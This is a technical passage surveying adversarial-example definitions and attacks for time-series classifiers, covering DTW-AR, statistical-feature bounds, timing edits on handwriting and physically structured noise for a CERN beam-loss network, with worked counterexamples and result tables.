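For most windows the containment also stops being strict when δ is small enough. A path that leaves the diagonal must at some point match two consecutive readings of X with a single reading v of X′. Those two pairs cost

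$$(X_i - v)^2 + (X_{i+1} - v)^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}(X_i - X_{i+1})^2,$$

with equality when v lies halfway between them. If δ is below half the smallest squared step between consecutive readings, every path other than the diagonal is too expensive, and the neighbourhoods coincide. For X = (0,1,0,1) this happens whenever δ is below 0.5. Recorded signals usually have some nearly level stretches, for instance around a peak, so for them it happens only at very small δ. The inequality also shows that warping is cheap where a signal changes slowly and expensive where it jumps. The amount of warping that a given δ permits thus depends on the sampling rate, since a slower sensor records larger steps.

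### Distances that do not add up

A norm obeys the triangle inequality, by which the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. DTW does not. Let

$$A = (0,1,1,1), \quad B = (0,0,0,1), \quad C = (0,0,0,2).$$

A and B contain the same two values in the same order, so warping makes them equal and their distance is 0. B and C differ only in the last reading, which gives a distance of 1. The distance from A to C is 3, as in the table above, although the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to only 1.

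Squared distances, including the squared Euclidean distance, often violate the triangle inequality, and taking square roots normally fixes this. Here the roots are 0, 1 and about 1.73, so the violation remains because 1.73 is greater than 0 + 1.

Like the narrow and wide pulses, A and B are at distance zero from each other but have different neighbourhoods. At δ = 1, C is a neighbour of B but not of A. Jain shows how large such effects can be in real data, using two recordings from the SmallKitchenAppliances dataset. Each has 720 readings but consists mostly of flat stretches. Collapsing every flat stretch to one reading leaves 25 readings in one recording and 35 in the other, and reduces the DTW distance between them from 73.2 to 49.1.

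The violation also means that two windows more than twice the radius apart can share a neighbour, which is impossible under a norm. If A and C are extended to ten steps, so that A has nine 1s and C has nine 0s, their DTW distance is 9, or 3 after taking the root. The ten-step version of B is at distance 0 from A and 1 from C, so the neighbourhoods of radius 1 around A and C overlap even though A and C are three radii apart. A wide gap between the classes in a dataset therefore guarantees less under DTW than under a norm.

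Lemire proved that no fixed factor makes the triangle inequality hold for windows of every length. However, after taking roots, the direct distance is at most $\sqrt{\min(2w+1,\,T)}$ times the sum of the other two. For T = 128, this factor is about 11 without a band and 5 with w = 12, so a band limits how badly the inequality can fail.

Violations are common in some kinds of data and absent from others. Lemire generated 100,000 triples of 100-step random walks, and 15% of them violated the inequality under DTW with squared differences. There were no violations in 100,000 triples of white noise, or in about 15 million triples of voice recordings from an earlier study that Lemire cites. Many sensor readings drift slowly, as random walks do, so researchers should check their own data before relying on the voice result.

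### The DTW-AR attack

The obvious way to attack a classifier within a DTW neighbourhood is to replace the distance in Carlini and Wagner's objective with DTW. DTW has no derivative where the optimal path switches, but soft-DTW, a smoothed version, does. Belkhouja and colleagues tried this and raised two objections. First, it takes a lot of computation, because each gradient step requires a new table with T² entries (164,025 for a Heartbeat window) and an attack takes thousands of steps. Second, the search follows one optimal path and finds one adversarial example, whereas adversarial training benefits from many.

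Their own method, DTW-AR (Dynamic Time Warping for Adversarial Robustness), chooses an alignment path P at random and keeps it fixed. It starts from $X_{adv} = X$ and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\max\Big[\max_{y \ne y_{target}} S_y(X_{adv}) - S_{y_{target}}(X_{adv}),\; \rho\Big] + \alpha_1\,\mathrm{cost}_P(X, X_{adv}) - \alpha_2\,\mathrm{cost}_{\text{diag}}(X, X_{adv}).$$

The first term is Carlini and Wagner's label term with a margin of 5 (ρ = −5), which makes the signal more likely to fool other networks. The second term keeps the signal close to X along the chosen path. The third rewards Euclidean distance from X, which steers the search towards signals that a norm-based attack would miss. The attacks used $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.5$, a step size of 0.01 and up to 5,000 steps.

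A fixed path has at most 2T − 1 pairs, or 809 for a Heartbeat window, so each step takes much less computation than with soft-DTW. DTW is the minimum cost over all paths, so the cost of any one path is an upper bound on it. If $\mathrm{cost}_P(X, X_{adv}) \le \delta$, then $\mathrm{DTW}(X, X_{adv}) \le \delta$, which guarantees that the signal is in the neighbourhood.

Rewarding Euclidean distance can leave the loss with no lower bound if the differences are squared. Take X = (0,1,2) and the path (1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (3,3). The path compares b, the second reading of the altered signal, with 2, and the diagonal compares it with 1. With squared differences and equal weights, b contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}[(2-b)^2 - (1-b)^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 2b)$, which falls without limit as b grows. Gradient descent would then push the signal further and further from X. With equal weights, this cannot happen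 if the path adds up unsquared distances, which the experiments seem to have used.

### Does the random path become the best one?

Belkhouja and colleagues make a stronger claim for the fixed path. According to their second theorem, minimising the cost along a random path is equivalent to minimising DTW. The random path is supposed to be the optimal one by the end of the search, so its cost would equal the DTW distance. *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning* repeats the theorem and adds the words "tight approximation".

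A window of three steps is enough to test the claim. Let X = (0,1,1), let P be the path (1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (3,3), and suppose that the label loss has already reached its floor, so that only the distance matters. To isolate the path, set $\alpha_2 = 0$. For an altered signal (a, b, c),

$$\mathrm{cost}_P = (0-a)^2 + (1-a)^2 + (1-b)^2 + (1-c)^2.$$

The best choice for b and c is 1. The reading a has to match both 0 and 1, so its best value is 0.5, halfway between them. The minimiser is (0.5, 1, 1), with a path cost of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The diagonal path matches the same signal to X with a path cost of 0.25. No path has a lower cost, because every path includes the pair (1, 1), which contributes 0.25. The DTW distance is therefore 0.25, half the cost of the first path.

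The upper bound holds in this test, but the equivalence does not. The minimisers also differ. X itself minimises DTW, at distance zero, but it has a cost of 1 along P because the path compares its second reading with its first. Minimising the path cost therefore moves the signal away from the original even when the classifier has no influence on the optimisation.

The error in the proof is the inference that minimising the sum minimises each term separately because no term is negative. This fails when one altered reading appears in two terms that are minimised by different values of that reading, as *a* does here.

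Belkhouja and colleagues also offer experimental support. They measure the gap between two paths with a score, PathSim, that is zero only for identical paths. On the single-channel dataset ECG200, the score between the random path and the optimal one fell towards zero during the search. This is plausible for a smooth signal, because neighbouring readings are almost equal and a compromise between them is close to both. In the three-step example, the score is at least one third, because no optimal path uses the pair (2, 1).

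DTW-AR overestimates how far a signal has moved. This does little practical harm to an attacker, because the method may discard some valid adversarial examples but doesn't accept invalid ones. One exact DTW computation at the end would give the true distance with little extra computation. The error is more serious for anyone who wants to know how close the nearest adversarial example is, since the search minimises the overestimate instead of the true distance.

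### Many paths, many examples

Different random paths lead to different adversarial examples for the same window. Belkhouja and colleagues ran the attack with several paths per window and counted the results that were more than 0.1 away from all the others. Depending on the dataset, these made up 87% to 93% of the results by Euclidean distance and 96% to 98% by DTW. The method produces varied examples, but an attack with a norm or soft-DTW could also find several if it started from several random points.

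With squared differences, two signals within 0.1 of each other by Euclidean distance are also within 0.1 by DTW, so DTW could not yield more distinct examples than Euclidean distance. The DTW figures are nevertheless higher, which suggests that the experiments summed unsquared distances between columns. If so, the containment theorem does not apply to them with the same δ, because it needs squared differences.

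Some random paths give useless results. The most extreme path matches the first reading of X with the whole altered signal, and the last reading of the altered signal with the rest of X. The signal with the smallest distance from X along this path is flat until it jumps at the last step, whatever X looks like. Belkhouja and colleagues saw that paths near the corners of the table, far from the diagonal, produced signals unlike the original, so they kept the random paths out of those regions.

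This restriction keeps the search away from some signals that one would expect δ to exclude. In a z-normalised channel of 128 steps, the flat line has a path cost of 128, and any reasonable bound would exclude it. But the published algorithm does not take δ as an input. It penalises distance but sets no limit on it, much like the attacks with an average-size penalty. The restriction applies only to the search. The definition still uses DTW without a band, so signals with extreme alignments remain in the neighbourhood if their distance is small enough. Using DTW with a band as DIST would make the definition match the search.

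### How well the attack works

DTW-AR always succeeded with white-box access, so transfer is the harder test. Belkhouja and colleagues tried the altered signals on recurrent networks (LSTMs) and transformers. The table gives each network's accuracy on unaltered windows and the share of altered windows that received the target label, before and after adversarial training with PGD:

| Dataset | LSTM accuracy | Attack success | Success after PGD training | Transformer accuracy | Attack success | Success after PGD training |
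|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 26% | 97% | 93% | 22% | 95% | 95% |
| Epilepsy | 61% | 89% | 75% | 61% | 85% | 65% |
| ERing | 74% | 98% | 91% | 38% | 73% | 69% |
| Heartbeat | 73% | 65% | 55% | 71% | 91% | 85% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 91% | 85% | 66% | 73% | 66% |

The success rates are high for an attack that never queries its target. The most convincing come from the LSTMs for ERing and RacketSports, which classify unaltered windows fairly well. The AtrialFibrillation rows are very weak evidence, because both networks do worse than random guessing among the three classes, which would be right about a third of the time. Belkhouja and colleagues restricted their main experiments to datasets on which the classifier beat random guessing, because they did not trust attack results on poor classifiers.

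Without a stated δ, these figures also do not measure the networks' robustness within any particular neighbourhood. Larger changes generally transfer better, so part of the success may come from signals that a strict bound would exclude. Results vary more across the rest of the multichannel archive. In some cases the attack succeeded on half of the windows or fewer, though the gradient attacks used for comparison did no better there.

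The reward for Euclidean distance seems useful. Networks adversarially trained on the usual norm-based attacks were easier to fool when $\alpha_2$ was above zero. This fits the argument that such training leaves networks vulnerable to some warped signals.

### An earlier attack on DTW classifiers

DTW had appeared earlier in the study of adversarial examples, as part of the classifier under attack. In *Adversarial sample crafting for time series classification with elastic similarity measures*, Oregi, Del Ser and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers that use DTW or a related measure to find the nearest training window. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no usable gradient, so they attacked a smoothed version, whose gradient shows how each reading affects the probability of a class.

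The gradient of DTW is simple as long as the optimal path P* stays the same. For reading j of the altered signal, it is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{DTW}(X, X')}{\partial X'_j} = 2 \sum_{i\,:\,(i,j)\in P^*} (X'_j - X_i).$$

DTW-AR uses the same formula with its random path in place of P*. The two methods differ in the role of DTW, which is part of the attack's target for Oregi and colleagues but limits the attacker for Belkhouja and colleagues.

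Oregi and colleagues also set no fixed bound on the distortion. They searched for the best trade-offs between two goals, a small distortion and a high chance of confusing the classifier. Unlike a single success rate, these trade-offs show how the chance of confusing the classifier rises as the permitted distortion grows.

### Attacking the timing directly

DTW-AR changes the values of the readings and uses warping only to measure the change. In July 2026, *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* presented an attack that edits the timing. The input is a series of pen positions with horizontal and vertical channels. In each round, the attacker inserts a point halfway between two neighbouring points and deletes a point elsewhere, so the number of time steps does not change. The rounds continue until the label changes or the attacker reaches a set limit.

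The attacker uses Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal activations with their gradients, to measure how strongly each time step supports the original label. The attacker then deletes the point that most supports the label and inserts a new point where support is lowest. The attack was much weaker when the attacker chose these places using the plain gradient of the loss. On handwritten digits, the network was still 64.6% accurate after that version of the attack, compared with 25.5% after the Grad-CAM version.

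One such edit is small under DTW with a shared path. If s is the distance between the two points around an insertion, the new point lies s/2 from each, so it adds at most s²/4. A deletion adds at most the squared distance from the deleted point to its nearer neighbour. The points between the insertion and the deletion move by one time step, which adds nothing under DTW but counts in full under a norm. However, the attack does not bound the DTW distance, which can build up over many rounds.

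Handwriting suits this approach because the shape of a letter determines its label, however fast the writer moved the pen. The table shows the accuracy of four networks on the digits of the Unipen dataset. The attacker had full access only to the first:

| Attack | First CNN (white-box) | Second CNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| PGD | 12.4% | 74.2% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
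| Carlini and Wagner | 0.7% | 93.9% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Gradient attack smoothed over time | 67.5% | 71.2% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| Editing the timing | 25.5% | 58.2% | 70.2% | 68.8% |

Attacks on the values do more damage when the attacker has full access to the network, but editing the timing works better on networks the attacker has never seen. The difference is larger on a dataset of 3,755 Chinese characters, where timing edits reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 53.6% and the transformer's to 47.9%, while no attack on the values reduced either below 89%. The only exception in the transfer tests was on lower-case letters, where the smoothed gradient attack reduced the second CNN's accuracy to 68.9%, compared with 70.5% for the timing edits.

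Some characters changed class after a single insertion and deletion, and the altered versions look almost identical to the originals. The mistake also depends on the attack. Timing edits tend to make the classifier label a 2 as a 4, while PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack tend to make it label a 2 as a 7. The digits 1 and 5 were the hardest to attack through timing, perhaps because their simple strokes leave little to rearrange.

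*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* compares the original and altered characters as drawn images. Most attacks on the values leave visible jitter in these images, while the timing edits leave little. Because an image doesn't show timing, this comparison favours an attack that changes mostly timing. It is still a reasonable test for a reader of handwriting, who sees only the finished shape, but no people took part in the evaluation.

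## The case for statistical features

Norms and DTW both compare signals reading by reading, although DTW may first shift the readings in time. Belkhouja and Doppa instead compare statistical summaries of the signals in their framework, TSA-STAT (Time-Series Attacks via STATistical Features). They observe that people understand signals more easily through statistical tools than from raw data. Classifiers that use statistical features also perform well. On this view, an altered signal with nearly the same features as the original should still belong to the same class, whereas a norm bound can allow signals from another class.

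The argument for statistical features has a gap. A feature helps a classifier if its values tend to differ between classes, but two signals with the same value may still belong to different classes.

### The definition and the choice of features

Let $S_{i,k}(X)$ be the value of feature i in channel k. The definition keeps the label-change condition and replaces the distance bound with

$$\max_k |S_{i,k}(X_{adv}) - S_{i,k}(X)| \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every feature } i.$$

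Each feature has its own bound $\varepsilon_i$, which makes sense because the features have different units. However, every channel must satisfy the same bound, so a limit on the mean has the same problem with mixed units as a norm does. An $l_\infty$ bound is a special case of this definition, in which the "feature" is the signal itself.

Belkhouja and Doppa limit the mean μ, the standard deviation σ, the root mean square (RMS) and either skewness or kurtosis. For a channel with readings $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, the last three are

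$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t^2}, \quad \mathrm{skewness} = \tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big(\tfrac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^3, \quad \mathrm{kurtosis} = \tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big(\tfrac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^4 - 3.$$

Skewness is positive when the unusual readings are mostly high ones, and kurtosis is large when a few readings are extreme.

RMS adds little to this list because RMS² = μ² + σ², as Belkhouja and Doppa note in an appendix. If the mean and standard deviation each change by at most ε, RMS changes by at most about 1.41ε.

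The list of candidates also included the median, the mode, the interquartile range and autocorrelation. On part of the WISDM data, Belkhouja and Doppa minimised the difference in each feature separately and dropped the features for which it did not shrink properly. They then repeated the test with larger sets of features and stopped at four, because a fifth would have added computation for negligible benefit. This procedure selects features that are easy to match, but ease of matching is little evidence of how well a feature protects the true label. A feature that an attacker struggles to preserve might be a more useful constraint.

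### The polynomial transformation and the loss

To search for adversarial examples, Belkhouja and Doppa apply a polynomial to the signal:

$$X_{adv} = \sum_{k=0}^{d} a_k X^k.$$

Each $a_k$ is an n by T matrix of coefficients, and the powers and products apply to each reading separately. With d = 2, a reading x becomes $a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2$, with different coefficients at every position. A WISDM window has 600 readings, so this polynomial has 1,800 coefficients.

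Gradient descent adjusts the coefficients to minimise the sum of two losses. The first is Carlini and Wagner's label term with a margin of 20. The second adds up, over the features, the largest change in any channel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{stat} = \sum_i \max_k |S_{i,k}(X_{adv}) - S_{i,k}(X)|.$$

Belkhouja and Doppa use this penalty because PGD would require projecting a signal onto the set of signals that satisfy the feature bounds, and there is no simple way to do that. They give the two losses equal weight and run up to 5,000 steps.

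The search doesn't strictly enforce the definition. Belkhouja and Doppa give no values for $\varepsilon_i$, and their printed stopping rule requires only that the combined loss fall below 0.1. The label term can go down to −20, so a signal could meet this rule with a statistical loss of 20. The feature differences became small in their convergence tests, but without a stated bound we can conclude less from the success rates, as with DTW-AR.

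The coefficients also start at random values, so the first candidate may look nothing like X, and the statistical loss restores only X's statistical features. Still, in two-dimensional maps of HAPT and WISDM, the altered signals lay close to the originals, in most cases closer than PGD's did. The maps show only the signals that the search found, and the definition allows many others.

### Do polynomials reach more signals?

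For a single input X, polynomial transformations and additive perturbations can produce exactly the same signals under the same feature bounds. Belkhouja and Doppa's first theorem, that polynomial transformations can produce all the signals additive perturbations can and some that they cannot, is wrong in this case. An additive perturbation can produce any altered signal Z by adding Z − X to X. A polynomial can produce it too, with $a_1 = 1$, $a_0 = Z - X$ and the other coefficients zero. Both methods can therefore produce every n by T matrix, and imposing the same bounds on both leaves the same signals.

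The proof reaches a different conclusion because it treats the perturbation as a constant, independent of X. This assumption doesn't hold for attacks such as PGD, which tailor the perturbation to each window.

A polynomial transformation suits a universal attack, in which the same transformation must work on many inputs. Suppose two windows have readings of 1 and 3 at the same position, and the attacker wants to change them to 1.5 and 2.5. Adding the same number to both readings cannot do this, but the polynomial 1 + 0.5x can. In general, a polynomial of degree d can turn any d + 1 windows into any d + 1 chosen signals, provided that no two windows share a value at any position. A fixed perturbation can do so only if every window needs the same change. A universal attack usually covers far more than d + 1 windows, so the polynomial cannot match every target exactly, but it is still more flexible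 than a fixed perturbation.

The experimental results are consistent with this narrower version of the theorem. In universal attacks on WISDM, polynomials of degree 1 or more worked better than a fixed additive perturbation, with no significant gain from degree 3 upwards.

For a single input, the polynomial can still affect the search. With d = 1, a step of plain gradient descent moves a reading x by 1 + x² times as much as it would with an additive perturbation. The search therefore changes large readings faster, which may help or hinder it.

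The universal attack also requires the attacker to know or guess which class the network initially predicts for each new input, because Belkhouja and Doppa fit a separate transformation for each possible prediction.

### Attack results on multichannel data

Belkhouja and Doppa used three multichannel datasets: WISDM, Character Trajectories (recordings of pen movements) and HAPT, which contains everyday activities and transitions between postures. They crafted the attacks on one convolutional network and also tried them on two others that they did not query. On HAPT and WISDM, the networks assigned the target label to at least 70% of the altered signals in most cases, including cases where the network had been adversarially trained on norm-based attacks.

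Belkhouja and Doppa take their attack's success against adversarially trained networks as evidence that norms are poorly suited to time series. A simpler explanation is that the feature bounds allow changes that a norm bound excludes, so the networks had not trained on those changes. The success rates do not show whether the altered signals kept their true labels.

Transfer to recurrent networks was weaker. The table gives the share of signals that received the target label, with the share expected if the network chose labels at random:

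| Dataset | Channels × time steps | Classes | LSTM | GRU | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPT | 6 × 200 | 12 | 37% | 43% | 8% |
| WISDM | 3 × 200 | 6 | 50% | 41% | 17% |
| Character Trajectories | 3 × 182 | 20 | 5.7% | 5.5% | 5% |

On Character Trajectories, the attack barely did better than chance. Statistical features are probably not the main reason, because the Carlini-Wagner attack also transferred to other networks at most 10% of the time on this dataset. Belkhouja and Doppa suggest that the dataset needs attacks adapted to it. On most of the datasets, the success rate rose towards 80% when any wrong label counted as a success.

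### Signals with the same features

The main objection to these features is that they ignore time order. Any reordering of a channel's readings, such as the shifted pulses earlier, is at distance zero from the original. A channel with 128 different readings has more than $10^{215}$ orderings. An attacker can also reorder each channel independently, which destroys the timing between channels. In the earlier pipe example, the two directions of flow have identical features.

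HAPT contains a more realistic example, because sitting down is roughly the reverse of standing up. An exact reversal of the movement would reverse the order of the accelerometer readings but leave all their features unchanged. Only the gyroscope features could distinguish the two movements, because the gyroscope readings would also change sign.

Reorderings are only a small fraction of the changes that leave a signal's features the same. A HAPT window has 1,200 readings, and keeping the mean, standard deviation and skewness of all six channels fixed imposes 18 equations on them. Fixing RMS as well adds none. In general, this leaves 1,182 independent directions in which the signal can change.

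z-normalisation makes the bounds weaker still. It fixes the mean, standard deviation and RMS of every channel, so three of the four features agree for every pair of normalised signals. Only skewness or kurtosis can separate them. Skewness is zero for a sine wave, a square wave and any other signal whose values are symmetric around the mean. Kurtosis does separate a sine wave from a square wave, but it cannot distinguish a signal from the same signal upside down.

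The features are more useful on raw accelerometer data, where the mean of each axis still depends on the wearer's posture and the standard deviation reflects how vigorously the wearer moves. Tight bounds on both would stop an attacker from turning a window of standing into one of lying down, or a window of stillness into one of running.

Feature bounds can also exclude harmless changes. If one reading in an otherwise flat channel of 200 readings rises slightly, the skewness is about 14, however small the rise. If the reading falls, the skewness is about −14. Two windows from a sensor at rest can therefore differ in skewness by about 28 because of a tiny difference in one reading.

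### Features that depend on time order

Defenders of TSA-STAT can reply that its definition works with any features, including ones that depend on time order. Autocorrelation is an obvious choice. At a lag of one step it is

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(x_t-\mu)(x_{t+1}-\mu)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\mu)^2}.$$

The signals (1,−1,1,−1,1,−1,1,−1) and (1,1,1,1,−1,−1,−1,−1) contain the same values in a different order, so all of Belkhouja and Doppa's features are equal for the two signals. The signals' lag-1 autocorrelations $r_1$ are −0.875 and 0.625, so a bound on $r_1$ would separate the rapid vibration from the single drop. Autocorrelation was one of the nine candidate features, but neither final set includes it.

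Adding autocorrelation would still leave the drop above at distance zero from the corresponding rise, because reversing a signal doesn't change its autocorrelation at any lag. In the pipe example, showing which sensor registered the pulse first requires a feature that compares the two channels at different lags.

Frequency features involve a similar trade-off. The Fourier transform represents a channel as a sum of waves, each with a size and a phase (its position in time). Reversing the signal leaves the sizes unchanged, so a bound on the sizes alone doesn't limit it. Bounding the total squared change in the Fourier coefficients, which combine size and phase, avoids this problem, but that total equals the squared Euclidean distance up to a constant factor, so the result is again a norm bound.

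*Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning* distinguishes general features from ones chosen for a particular domain. Belkhouja (2024), in *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning*, describes a domain-specific version called StatOpt for recognising activities. It keeps skewness and kurtosis but replaces the other features with body acceleration, which combines the three accelerometer axes:

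$$b_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2} - 1.$$

Here $x_t$, $y_t$ and $z_t$ are the readings on the three axes in multiples of gravity. The formula gives one value per time step, so comparing these values step by step accounts for time order. But $b_t$ is zero for anyone who keeps still, whether standing or lying down. Without a bound on the means, StatOpt loses the posture information that made the original features useful on raw data.

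The same dissertation describes a related method for handling missing sensor data, which uses mean absolute error as one of its statistical features. If this is the average absolute difference between corresponding readings, it is the $l_1$ norm of their difference divided by the number of readings.

### Frequency in later attacks

Later attacks use frequency to shape the perturbation and a norm to measure or limit its size. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* adds a Fourier term to an attack's loss to favour rapid fluctuations. On the single-channel UCR datasets, this reduced the average $l_2$ distance by 30% to 44%, depending on the network, and slightly raised success rates. Tiwari found that slow changes did the most damage to ECG and EEG classifiers, which suggests that the most effective frequencies for an attack depend on the data.

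In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also favour rapid fluctuations, because people notice slow shifts more easily. Their attack mainly changes the part of the signal that best distinguishes its class, and it removes the slowest components of the perturbation. Its perturbations were about 17% smaller in $l_2$ norm than those of earlier attacks, and its success rates were comparable. The slowest component is the perturbation's average, so removing it leaves the signal's mean unchanged. The attack would therefore satisfy any bound on the change in the mean, although Gu and colleagues impose only an $l_2$ bound.

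*Fre-CW* (2025) attacks forecasting networks by combining a loss on the sample values with a loss on their frequencies. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* edits frequencies directly but rescales the result to satisfy an $l_\infty$ bound, because a small change to a few frequencies can produce a large spike in the signal.

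## The case for physically plausible changes

Norms, dynamic time warping and feature bounds all measure how much two signals differ, regardless of how the second could have arisen. A fourth approach limits changes to the raw signal, before any rescaling, to those that sensor noise, the sensor's electronics or an attacker with limited means could cause. The neighbourhood of X then contains the signals that the sensor could have reported instead of X.

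Let Δ(X) be the set of perturbations that could plausibly happen to X, and let C be the whole deployed pipeline, from the raw window to the label. The requirement is

$$C(X+P) = C(X) \quad \text{for every } P \in \Delta(X).$$

If a classifier fails this test, a disturbance within the assumed limits could change the labels it assigns in service. A failure under a general distance, by contrast, may involve a signal the equipment could never produce.

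In April 2026, Fink and colleagues published a study that applies this view to a network in use, CERN's beam-loss classifier. As the crystal rotates, two monitors record particles lost from the beam. The software z-normalises each channel of a window and puts zeros in front of any window shorter than 630 time steps. A convolutional network then assigns the window one of three labels.

### Shared and independent noise

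Some disturbances affect both monitors at once and others affect only one. Fink and colleagues therefore split the perturbation of channel c at time t into two parts:

$$P_{c,t} = \sigma_c\big(\varepsilon^{\text{com}}_c\, u_t + \varepsilon^{\text{ind}}_c\, v_{c,t}\big), \qquad |u_t| \le 1,\; |v_{c,t}| \le 1.$$

Both channels share the same $u_t$, but $v_{c,t}$ can differ between them. Each channel has its own budget for each part, measured in units of the channel's standard deviation $\sigma_c$ over the window. The main experiments use 0.10 for the shared part and 0.02 for the independent part, so no reading can change by more than 0.12 standard deviations. Fink and colleagues based these values on the noise in ordinary monitor recordings and regard them as a conservative upper limit.

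An $l_\infty$ bound of 0.12 sets the same limit for each reading, but it allows one channel to rise by 0.12 while the other falls by 0.12, a difference of 0.24. Under the structured bound, the two changes can differ by at most 0.04. At a single time step, the structured bound allows about 31% of the pairs of changes that the $l_\infty$ bound allows, and over hundreds of time steps the share is practically zero.

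Budgets in multiples of $\sigma_c$ suit noise that is proportional to the signal, but they fit the physical argument poorly for a monitor with a constant level of electronic noise, which would need a fixed limit in physical units.

### Perturbations that no raw signal can produce

Standard attack software perturbs the network's input, which here is the normalised window. Fink and colleagues prove that this can't represent the intended threat, because for any window whose channels vary and any ε > 0, the $l_\infty$ neighbourhood of the normalised window contains inputs that no raw signal produces.

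Normalisation gives every channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Changing a single reading, even by less than ε, shifts the mean away from 0, so normalisation can never output the resulting channel.

Suppose an attack changes the label by lowering the peak of the normalised pulse (−0.5, −0.5, 2, −0.5, −0.5) to 1.9. The mean is now −0.02 instead of 0, so no recording could have produced this input after normalisation. Normalising it again restores the original pulse exactly.

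Almost all inputs are impossible, although the theorem proves only that some are. Each channel must satisfy two equations, one for its mean and one for its standard deviation, and a randomly perturbed channel will almost never satisfy both. How much this matters depends on the perturbation. Adding 0.12 to every reading has no effect once the pipeline normalises the result. Rapidly alternating between adding and subtracting 0.12 typically leaves the mean at 0 and raises the standard deviation to about 1.007, so some raw signal produces almost the same input.

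Padding causes a similar problem, because an attack on the network's input can change the values in front of a short window, which should always be zero.

Fink and colleagues solve both problems with an extra layer in front of the network. The attacker adjusts the numbers $u_t$ and $v_{c,t}$, and the layer turns them into a raw perturbation, adds it to the recording, normalises the result and restores the padding. Ordinary PGD works because gradients pass through every step and projection only requires clipping the adjustable numbers to between −1 and 1. A structured physical bound can therefore be almost as convenient as a norm. Proving robustness is harder, because normalisation involves a variance, a square root and a division, which many verification tools cannot handle without special additions.

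### What each simplification does to the score

Clean accuracy on the 296 test windows was 0.939. For each attack, the table gives the share of windows whose label did not change, both as reported by the attack software (Foolbox or ART) and as measured when Fink and colleagues ran every candidate through the real pipeline.

| Attack | Library | Reported by the software | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
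| Structured noise, full pipeline | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| $l_\infty$ bound, full pipeline | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| $l_\infty$ bound on the normalised input | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |
| Structured noise, full pipeline | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Structured noise, original mean and standard deviation kept | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Structured noise, padding open to change | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |

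The naive attack on the normalised input changes the label of 268 of the 296 windows, but only 69 of these attacks also succeed in the real pipeline. The other 199 rely on changes to the padding, or on inputs that normalisation would not produce, so they are not evidence about the deployed system.

Checking the candidates afterwards does not fully correct the estimate. When the attack takes normalisation and padding into account from the start, it succeeds on 98 windows under an $l_\infty$ bound of the same size, 29 more than the naive attack after checking. The naive attack missed some possible inputs because it was searching among impossible ones. The last row shows the same effect within ART. An attack that may alter the padding underestimates the network's robustness before the check (0.716 against 0.838) and overestimates it afterwards (0.919).

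The remaining difference, between 0.669 and 0.794, comes from the noise model, which protects another 37 windows by requiring the channels to move mostly together. This assumes that the check covers the padding and the limit for each channel, as Fink and colleagues describe it, but not the relation between the channels. If it also covered that relation, the 98 successes would be valid under the structured bound too, and 0.794 would be a serious overestimate.

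Fink and colleagues stress the gap of about 70 percentage points between 0.095 and 0.794. About 57 of those points come from including the pipeline in the attack, and about 13 come from the correlated noise. Researchers who know nothing about a sensor's noise can still avoid the larger error by including the pipeline, because they know how their own code prepares the data.

### Fine-tuning at three budgets

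Fink and colleagues then trained the finished network further on adversarial examples that PGD generated during training. They tested it at half, one and two times the main budget:

| Shared / independent budget | Original network | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation (clean accuracy) | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20 / 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 |

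Robustness improved at every budget, by 18.6 percentage points at the largest. Clean accuracy did not fall, but it rose by only one window out of 296, which is too little to support the suggestion that adversarial examples also served as useful extra training data. Fink and colleagues say that fine-tuning worked better than adversarial training from the start, but they give no figures for that comparison.

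The choice of budget affects the score more than the defence does. Doubling the main budget halves the original network's robust accuracy, and the fine-tuned network scores lower at the doubled budget than the original network does at the main budget. If the noise estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the conclusion about the classifier changes.

### One perturbation across many windows

A single misclassified window may do little harm in a live stream, since correct classifications of the next windows can make up for it. Fink and colleagues therefore define an adversarial sequence as a run of overlapping windows that are all misclassified because of one perturbation of the recording. Consecutive windows share every reading except the oldest and the newest, and a shared reading must have the same altered value in all of them. Attacks that treat each window separately ignore this constraint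 and can assign many different values to the same reading.

The requirement makes the attacker's task harder at each step. Once one window is fixed, the attacker can alter only the newest reading in each channel of the next window. If some permitted change to those readings fools the classifier on the next window too, Fink and colleagues call the first adversarial window extendable. Proving that a window is not extendable means proving that no such change exists, which is an ordinary robustness problem with very few free variables.

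To construct a sequence, they optimised a single perturbation against all the chosen windows together. In their example, the perturbation made the network label 16 consecutive windows "partial well" instead of "channeling", while the rest of the trace looked unchanged. An operator who waited for several windows to agree would still have been misled. This one example on one trace proves that such sequences exist but does not measure how common they are.

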